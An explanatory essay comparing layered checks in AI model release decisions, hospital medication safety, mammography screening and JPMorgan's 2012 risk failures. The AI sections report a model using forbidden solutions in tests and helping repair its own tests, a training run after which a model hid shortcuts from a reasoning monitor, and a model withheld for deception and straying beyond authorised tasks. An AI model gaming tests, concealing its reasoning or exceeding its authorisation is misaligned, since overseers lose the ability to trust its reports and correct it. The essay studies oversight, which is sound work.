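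### A survey of 16 employees

The automated tests could not settle whether the model could do a researcher's job, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools and supporting software, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it.

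Anthropic then contacted the five who had said "likely" or "already". Some of their other answers were inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

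It was reasonable to question answers that contradicted each other, but Anthropic followed up only on the answers that pointed to higher risk. Suppose four of 16 employees believe a model has reached the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six employees then report that the model has reached the threshold, three of them by mistake. Talking to those six corrects the three false alarms but doesn't find the fourth employee who believes the model has reached the threshold, so the miss rate stays at one in four.

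The follow-up also means the survey wasn't anonymous. Employees know a new model better than almost anyone outside the company, but their employer wants to release it, and they could see what a "likely" answer might lead to.

Choosing which employees to survey is also difficult. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, but it acknowledged that people who use a model less may not know what it can do.

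### METR's review of the argument

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic showed METR the survey questions.

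The lowest likelihood staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box, so even unanimous answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities. The title referred to the safety level in question, and the opening line described the survey as a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

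One of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but METR objected that the Risk Report then couldn't claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to believe the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

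A better survey wouldn't have resolved METR's other main objection, that research can speed up dramatically before AI automates all of it. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though no model could fully replace a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those are good reasons, but the months of use came after the release, so the officers couldn't have considered that evidence in February.

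METR's review couldn't have stopped the release either, because it officially began on 6 March. Anthropic supplied confidential material, including an internal review of the Risk Report, and METR found the public summaries consistent with what it saw. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it removed no text. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

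METR expected the review to improve the public record. It published a version that assumed Anthropic would correct the account of the missing answer and add that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, a word the Risk Report had left out.

In the system card, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also limited the damage that a wrong survey result could do by writing its case on misaligned goals as if Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. It published this document, the Sabotage Risk Report, on 10 February, shortly after the release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found its evidence generally clear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for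 Opus 5.

### A model that helped repair its own tests

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company itself warned that a model with bad goals could influence how its own abilities were measured, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and consistent goals of their own, and it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if the model helped to maintain the tests that produced the evidence. Results from outside testers are more useful here if those testers use their own software.

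An unintended mistake can also affect both a model's work and the check on that work. If a model misunderstands a task and also repairs the program that grades it, the program may accept the same misunderstanding. Rerunning a sample of tests on software that the model has not modified would show whether its repairs had changed the scores.

AI can also find faults in the tests. Anthropic had Claude compare results across the autonomy tests, and Claude found grading failures and two subtasks in which Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions. People had found the same kind of violation by the previous model when they read its transcripts. Anthropic didn't think the faults changed its overall assessment, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. Forbidden solutions can inflate that score, but overestimating a model's capabilities errs on the side of caution.

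### What changed by Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic adopted a new version of its scaling policy in February 2026 and first applied it to Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, the new version relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all its models, and the company must explain how a significantly more capable model affects the latest report.

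An AI company may judge a new model by comparing it with an older one. This saves work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low". A month later, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk to "low". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

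By September, Anthropic was also asking broader questions about research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 considered whether the model could substitute for the company's scientists and engineers, and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from being able to replace these staff and that internal measures didn't show such a doubling. The question about pace addresses METR's objection that research could accelerate before full automation.

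Staff estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. In the February survey, the median employee thought Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Seven months later, with a better model, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both findings may be correct, because development also depends on computing power and on work that AI doesn't speed up. But the employees may also have overestimated their gains, as METR's experience suggests.

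METR had begun evaluating models before their release, but with limited evidence of its own. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic had turned to staff opinion when its tests became too easy, and METR now partly relied on that opinion too. If Anthropic's employees misjudge a model, both layers of oversight can make the same mistake.

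For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to test whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. METR said it did not check compliance with the company's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's system card accurately describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion about research ability. A reader who took those findings as approval of the whole release would be relying on checks METR did not make.

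Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was somewhat uncertain. These observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. METR referred readers to a more recent assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

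Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR states these conditions at the top of each summary, so readers can take them into account, but they can't see what a company changed.

A company also uses its models before releasing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers with large software migrations during prerelease testing. Risks from this internal use would bypass a check done only before public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on a review done before internal deployment, as well as Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Claude's review may catch errors in the argument, but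 it adds little independence when the models being assessed are also versions of Claude.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of cheating or bad intentions. METR, for instance, could see Mythos 5.1's reasoning when testing it. This evidence is useful only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

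In October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Training strengthens whatever avoids a penalty. If the penalty depends partly on what the model writes, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning finds those 90. After training, the model still takes 100 but mentions only 60, so the monitor finds 60. The developer sees a third fewer shortcuts although the behaviour hasn't changed, and the monitor now misses 40% of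 them instead of 10%.

The damage also affects later layers. An outside reviewer who reads the same reasoning will miss the same shortcuts, and an officer who receives both reports will see two checks that agree. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalise shortcuts it detects in the model's actions, for instance by checking whether the code solves the task. The written reasoning then remains available as separate evidence.

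The principle also applies to people. If Anthropic had rewarded teams for low-risk survey answers, the next survey would probably have contained more of them, whatever the staff believed. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but METR's concern about the one-sided follow-up is based on a milder form of the same effect.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Test results can lead a company to stop a major release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

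OpenAI's tests had found behaviour that the company considered unacceptable, and it could act on that without knowing the limits of the model's abilities. In February, Anthropic had been trying to show that an ability was absent, which is harder because a model may do better with tools nobody has tried yet. On the code-speed test, for example, an experimental setup more than doubled Opus 4.6's result.

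The decision also shows what happens when a check goes against the company's commercial interest, which a record of approvals doesn't show. OpenAI gave up a planned release and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is good evidence that the tests could stop a release. It doesn't show how often they miss faults, because a model whose faults went undetected would have been released.

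OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The significance of a later model's better result depends on how the developer achieved it. Training on cases much like the test cases could raise the score without removing the cause of the deception. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training and use them only to judge the finished model.

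## Double checks and second readers in medicine

In a large hospital, a doctor orders a medicine, software checks the dose against set limits, a pharmacist approves the order, and a nurse checks the medicine against the order before giving it. In July 2013, an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one got through all these checks at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital, and a 16-year-old boy swallowed them all.

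Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved for his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. He also went through the case step by step in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

### From one tablet to 38½

The boy had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and he was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, and the hospital meant to continue this.

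According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the mistake arose when a pharmacist asked the resident (a doctor in specialist training) to correct her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160, but the software had kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so her order became one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. The dose-entry screen needed only a number and a unit, and it was designed on the assumption that she would want the last unit used. Wachter told Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015) that the unit should be as obvious as whether caps lock is on.

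The software did flag the dose, first to the resident and later to the pharmacist, but both clicked past the alerts. The alerts checked for the right problem, but they could help only if someone read them. According to *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book, even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set off an alert.

The hospital required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse. This pharmacist worked with three others in a room the size of a motorhome and also had to handle alerts about many other medicines. He could have compared the total dose with the boy's weight or usual dose at home. But the screen showed 160, the number he had asked for. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the wrong unit.

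The order then went to a packaging robot that UCSF had bought for $7 million. The robot packed whatever an order contained, right or wrong, and it accurately packed the 38½ tablets in this one. In earlier years a technician would have poured the tablets out of a jar, and Wachter thinks that person would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Counting tablets by hand had also served as a safety check, which was easy to overlook when a machine took over the job. A pharmacist quoted on Rough Type, Nicholas Carr's blog, said the hospital had also stopped having pharmacists check the robot's output because it had paid so much for such an accurate machine.

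The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and found the order strange. She was the first person in the chain with both the tablets and the patient in front of her, but she didn't want to look foolish and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process. She knew a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected the barcode scan to settle any remaining doubt. The boy had less reason than most patients to object, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

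When the nurse scanned the first tablet, the system showed the dose as incomplete and prompted her to scan 38 more. The scan checked only whether the medicine matched the order, so it could not catch an error in the order itself. She needed a second opinion on the order, but she took the match as evidence that the dose was safe.

The boy later became anxious and mildly confused, with tingling and numbness all over (The Hospitalist, *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, 2016). He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing (WGBH, *When Technology and Patient Care Collide*, 2016). He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

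### What a barcode can and can't catch

The robot and the scanner worked from the same order, so neither could detect an error in it, and adding a third machine that read the order would not have helped. The alerts, the pharmacist and the nurse had access to other evidence, such as the boy's weight, his usual dose or the sight of the tablets. These checks could have caught the error, but they were also the most open to human pressures. Overload weakened the alerts, and reliance weakened the nurse's check.

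Barcode scanning can help catch a different kind of error, in which staff carry out a correct order wrongly. AHRQ PSNet, the US health-care quality agency's patient safety site, describes a doctor who correctly ordered 800 mg of an anti-seizure drug. The nurse misread this as 8,000 mg and gave that dose, and the patient died within minutes. The correct dose required four vials and the nurse used 32, so a scanner that counted vials against the order would have blocked the fifth. The same scanner would have allowed all 32 if the doctor had mistakenly typed 8,000 mg.

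UCSF changed its software and procedures after the overdose, and fired nobody. Wachter still thinks computers make care safer overall. He says he wouldn't go to a hospital without computerised ordering, because misread handwriting used to kill many patients. The overdose is a reason to examine which errors a new system introduces and which informal checks it removes, but one case can't show whether the system prevents more errors than it causes.

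### Alerts that doctors stop reading

In one interview, Wachter put the number of alerts at UCSF at tens of thousands a month. In Perna's *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), he put it at two million. He may have been counting different kinds of alert. Most were false alarms on either count, and staff learned to dismiss them. This is alert fatigue, in which a stream of unimportant warnings makes people less likely to notice an important one.

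Doctors elsewhere dismiss most alerts too. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. Earlier studies found rates from 58% to 96%. A doctor who reads an alert and finds that it doesn't apply to the patient should override it, so a high override rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, but there is a danger that doctors will start dismissing alerts automatically.

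*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them. The researchers then switched off two types of alert, which removed about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in what doctors prescribed. Those alerts had probably rarely influenced anyone. Switching them off did little visible harm, but prescribing patterns can't show whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

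That second effect could matter more than the first. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts a week, 20 of them serious, and doctors properly read a quarter of all alerts, so they catch five serious problems. The hospital then removes 800 alerts, including four serious ones by mistake. If doctors now read three-quarters of the remaining 200, they catch 12 of the 16 serious problems. If they still read only a quarter, they catch four, one fewer than before. Removing alerts therefore helps doctors catch more serious problems only if they read a larger share of the alerts that remain. A hospital could test this by recording how doctors respond to alerts that experts have judged to be serious.

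*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Busy wards may produce both more alerts and more fatigue, so the alerts may not be the cause. The review lists three remedies that have worked on a small scale: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores. The last seems risky, because doctors who dismiss alerts out of fatigue would train the software to hide warnings they should have read.

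For an order like the one at UCSF, a hospital could also block any dose far above the usual maximum until a second person has recalculated it. The block would come up rarely enough for staff to take it seriously. It would need an exception for emergencies and unusual treatments, and if the hospital set the limit too low, staff would soon learn to get around the block, as they had learned to get past the alerts.

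### When a second nurse hears the answer first

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, and children's hospitals have done so for decades. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by holding up a syringe and asking, "Three millilitres, yes?"

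Suppose, as an invented example, that a nurse miscalculates 50 of 1,000 doses. A second nurse who hears each answer before checking it looks for reasons to agree and accepts 40 of the 50 mistakes. A second nurse who calculates each dose independently misses a mistake only by arriving at the same wrong answer. That may happen for ten of the 50, perhaps because a label is confusing. The independent nurse will also sometimes be wrong when the first nurse was right, and the disagreement will take both of them time to sort out.

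Researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports that the nurses nearly always carried out the double checks that hospital policy required. The policy called for independent checks, but the researchers wrote in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that only 1% were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went.

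These primed checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors than checks by one nurse. They took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The researchers observed at most about 50 independent checks, too few to show how well such checks work.

When nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, errors were less common and less serious. One explanation is that a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and the colleague then looks for a particular problem. Another is that careful nurses both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. Since the researchers only observed the nurses, they couldn't separate the two. Only the first explanation would support giving nurses more freedom to choose when to double-check.

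Earlier research on routine double checks is no more encouraging. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) covered 13 studies. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, only one high-quality study showed fewer errors with double-checking, and none showed less harm to patients. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that six of the 13 studies measured only whether nurses did the checks, and that most studies of double-checking didn't separate independent checks from primed ones. This is a fair objection to abandoning double checks altogether, but it isn't evidence that they work in a hospital where nearly all checks are primed.

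The latest systematic review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), looks at why nurses skip or shorten the procedure. They are often interrupted, have no second nurse available, work in crowded rooms or consider the medicine low-risk. The review also points out that a record of a completed double check doesn't prove that the second nurse worked independently or paid attention. Both nurses sign the same form either way, so a manager who audits the signatures will find almost perfect compliance even if many of the checks were poor.

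Double checking is particularly hard in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step together but didn't recognise the error. In the other 15, the check apparently never covered that step. A checklist that names each step might help with the second group, but catching errors in the first requires somebody to redo the calculation.

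Even a fully independent second nurse might not have prevented the UCSF overdose. If that nurse had counted the tablets and compared them with the order, both numbers would again have been 38½. A checker also needs evidence from a source other than the order. In this case, asking what the boy took at home would have shown that his usual dose was one tablet.

### Replacing most second readers of mammograms

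In breast screening, two readers are more likely to provide separate evidence, because each can examine the scan itself. In Sweden, two doctors normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. This takes a lot of specialists' time, and most women screened don't have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed a second doctor.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the women were aged 40 to 74 and that, in the AI group, a commercial system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One doctor read scans scored 1 to 9, and two doctors read those scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* explains that the system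 also marked suspicious areas for the doctors to look at.

In earlier results from the trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced doctors' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Every scan still had at least one reader, so the largest possible reduction was about 50%.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that doctors miss fewer dangerous ones. To check that, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and others (2026), reported the final results in January.

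| Result | Two doctors, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (cancers found at screening, as a share of these plus interval cancers) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Several headlines reported a 12% fall in interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and if the methods were equally good, a difference of at least 11 would still occur by chance about two times in five. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes the result more accurately.

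The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it also needs careful interpretation. The percentages imply that screening found about 262 cancers in the standard group and 338 in the AI group. Screening therefore found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case AI led to earlier treatment. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the diagnosis did only harm. Results from later screening rounds could help to separate these groups.

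AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype and 21% fewer large tumours. Screening most needs to catch these cancers early, so the direction is encouraging. But each percentage is less certain than the overall figure because it is based on fewer cases.

The doctors had the AI's marks to guide them, and a second doctor read only the riskiest scans. Either change could have raised detection, and the trial can't show which one did. The practical result is still strong for a hospital short of radiologists, because doctors did a little over half the usual reading, sent no larger share of healthy women for unnecessary tests, and missed no more cancers than the trial's margin allowed.

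### Radiologists who follow a wrong suggestion

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

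The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among those with moderate experience, and from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced. This is automation bias.

Later work suggests experience may be less of a safeguard than this pattern implies. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience didn't reliably predict which radiologists the AI would help, and wrong AI predictions made the radiologists' judgments worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that giving the AI to its senior staff solves the problem.

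Dratsch and MASAI are compatible because they answer different questions. Dratsch measured what happens when the AI is wrong, and to do so made it wrong in 30% of the test cases. MASAI measured the overall result with a real system, whose errors may have been much rarer. Take the moderately experienced radiologists, who were right 81% of the time with a correct suggestion and 25% with a wrong one, and suppose they would be right 70% of the time without any AI. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, their accuracy with its help is:

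81% × (1 − e) + 25% × e

At an AI error rate of 5%, the doctors get 78% of cases right, so the AI helps. At 30%, they get 64% right and would do better without it. The AI stops helping when its error rate reaches about 20%. The 70% accuracy assumed for doctors without the AI is invented, and these ratings use a finer scale than the screening decision of whether to call a woman back. But the formula shows that the AI can improve average results even when automation bias is strong. The benefit can also disappear without any change in the doctors, for example if a clinic uses the AI on a new type of scanner and its error rate rises.

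MASAI also assigned a second doctor to the scans that the AI rated as highest risk, so each doctor could catch some of the other's mistakes. A cancer that the AI scores low is more worrying, because only one doctor reads the scan, and the low score and absence of marks may reassure that doctor. If the doctor misses the cancer, it could show up later as an interval cancer. The final results make a large overall increase in interval cancers unlikely, but better detection on other scans could hide an increase among those with low scores.

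Screening programmes could test whether a low AI score leads doctors to miss cancers by checking how often doctors find cancers that the AI scored low. They could also mix old scans of known cancers that the AI missed into the normal workload, and compare doctors who see the AI's score with doctors who don't.

The single reading would be more independent if the doctor recorded a verdict before seeing the AI's score or marks, then looked at the marks and decided whether to change it. MASAI saved time mostly by dropping the second doctor on low-scoring scans, which doesn't require the first doctor to see the score. Recording a verdict first would take longer on scans where the doctor and the AI disagree, and doctors might still defer to the AI too easily. But the programme could record every changed verdict and count how often the change was for the worse.

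## Risk control, audit and personal certification in finance

Large banks have separate departments check the risks their businesses take, in an arrangement called the three lines. The first line is the business that takes the risk, such as a lending team or a trading desk. The second is an independent risk function, which measures the risk, monitors limits and can object. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. An outside accounting firm audits the published accounts, and government supervisors examine the bank itself.

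For a loan to a property developer, the lending team judges whether the developer can repay. The risk function checks that the bank isn't lending too much to property as a whole. Months later, internal audit samples loan files to see whether both did their checks.

The main criticism is that the business may start to treat risk as someone else's job. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards wrote in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the arrangement had "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the system blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the money. A trader's bonus depends on profit, so the trader has a financial incentive to rely on the risk department to turn down risky trades.

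The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised the "three lines of defense" model in 2020, dropping "of defense" from the name and describing roles instead of departments. Management is responsible for both taking and controlling risks. Second-line specialists help, but management keeps that responsibility. Internal audit stays independent of management but is supposed to talk to it regularly. The revision addresses the criticism in its wording, but it can't change how a bank pays its traders or whether a risk manager can win an argument with them.

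### How traders valued their own positions

JPMorgan Chase had all of these layers in 2012, when one of its portfolios lost at least $6.2 billion. The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and it held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Bruno Iksil traded the portfolio in London, and other traders called him the "London Whale" because his positions were big enough to move the market.

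*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces the bank's loss on the trades. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. By then it was losing money, and the traders were underreporting the losses.

Dealers quote two prices for such a contract, one to buy and one to sell. The traders had normally valued positions at the midpoint, but in early 2012 they began to use prices closer to whichever end made the loss look smaller. If dealers quote 98 and 102 per 100 of face value, the midpoint is 100. Using 101 instead adds $100 million to the value of a holding with a face value of $10 billion, while staying within the quoted range.

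By 16 March the traders had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices the loss would have been at least $593 million.

A separate unit, the valuation control group, checked the traders' prices at the end of each month. It accepted any price within a set tolerance of an independent one. This can catch a single price that is far off, but it's a weak test for many small deviations in the same direction, because each price passes and nobody adds up the differences.

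In May the bank's controllers reviewed the prices used at the end of March. They calculated that the reported loss of $719 million would have been about $1.2 billion at midpoint prices, but still concluded that the traders' prices were consistent with industry practice. JPMorgan abandoned that conclusion in July, after listening to recordings of the traders' calls, and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after tax.

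The banks on the other side of the trades provided a better check. They had their own valuations and money at stake, and in April their disputes with JPMorgan over how much collateral was due reached $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank also valued similar contracts closer to the midpoint, and neither comparison required the traders' cooperation.

### A risk model that halved the reported risk

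JPMorgan's risk function relied heavily on value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank used a 95% level, so losses should have exceeded the VaR on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over the bankwide limit of $125 million.

The bank raised the firmwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month because, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), it expected a new model to produce a lower figure. On 27 January the new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach although the traders had not sold anything.

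There was a reasonable case for a new model, since staff thought the old one overstated the risk and new international capital rules were coming. But the analyst who built it worked for the traders, had never built a VaR model and was under pressure to finish. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* notes in its digest of the Senate report that none of this broke the bank's rules. The same analyst then ran the model, which required someone to upload trading data by hand every day.

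JPMorgan's task force, in its final report of January 2013, described a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. The model needed the relative change in certain market rates from one day to the next. The analyst had meant to divide the change by the average of the two rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

Intended: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

In the spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

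The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is always twice the average, so the error halved every change and, as Forensic Legibility also notes, the volatility that went into the model. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 9.5% and the spreadsheet gives 4.8%.

If daily results follow a bell curve and a VaR model assumes half the true volatility, losses will exceed the VaR on about one day in five instead of one in 20. The task force also found other errors, so the formula doesn't explain the whole fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

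A second team, the Model Review Group, had to approve the model before the bank could use it. In this step, called independent model validation, people who didn't build a model test its theory, data and results. The group noticed that the calculation was done by hand in spreadsheets and was prone to error. It approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office never did. The group also accepted very limited tests against past results because the office said it lacked the data. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review.

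The reviewers therefore had a warning about this type of error and passed it on as a follow-up task. If they had written their own code to recalculate a few days' figures from the raw market rates, they would probably have found numbers about twice as large. The model's documentation couldn't have revealed the error, because it described the formula the analyst had intended.

### One number, several layers

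The VaR figure fed almost every later check. Some of the office's limits were set in terms of VaR, so a model that halved the figure would let traders take twice the risk before anyone had to act. Senior managers saw reported risk fall while the portfolio grew. On 13 April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million, without mentioning the new model. On 10 May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

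The low number from one spreadsheet was a shared cause of failure because it reassured the traders, risk managers, executives and investors, even though they were separate groups with different interests. Another committee that received the same daily report wouldn't have helped.

Other measures did show the danger. In late February the comprehensive risk measure, which estimates losses over a year instead of a day, put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion. The office's head of market risk wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". The estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, but a figure that high called for an investigation. Another measure, the portfolio's sensitivity to small moves in credit prices, exceeded its limit by more than 1,000%.

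The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The usual response was to question the measure or raise the limit. A breach is supposed to prompt a discussion about selling, but when hundreds lead to nothing, the next one is easy to ignore, like the drug alerts that doctors click past. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said the limits were also "not granular enough", according to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. The office had no limits specific to this portfolio that would have stopped it from growing so large.

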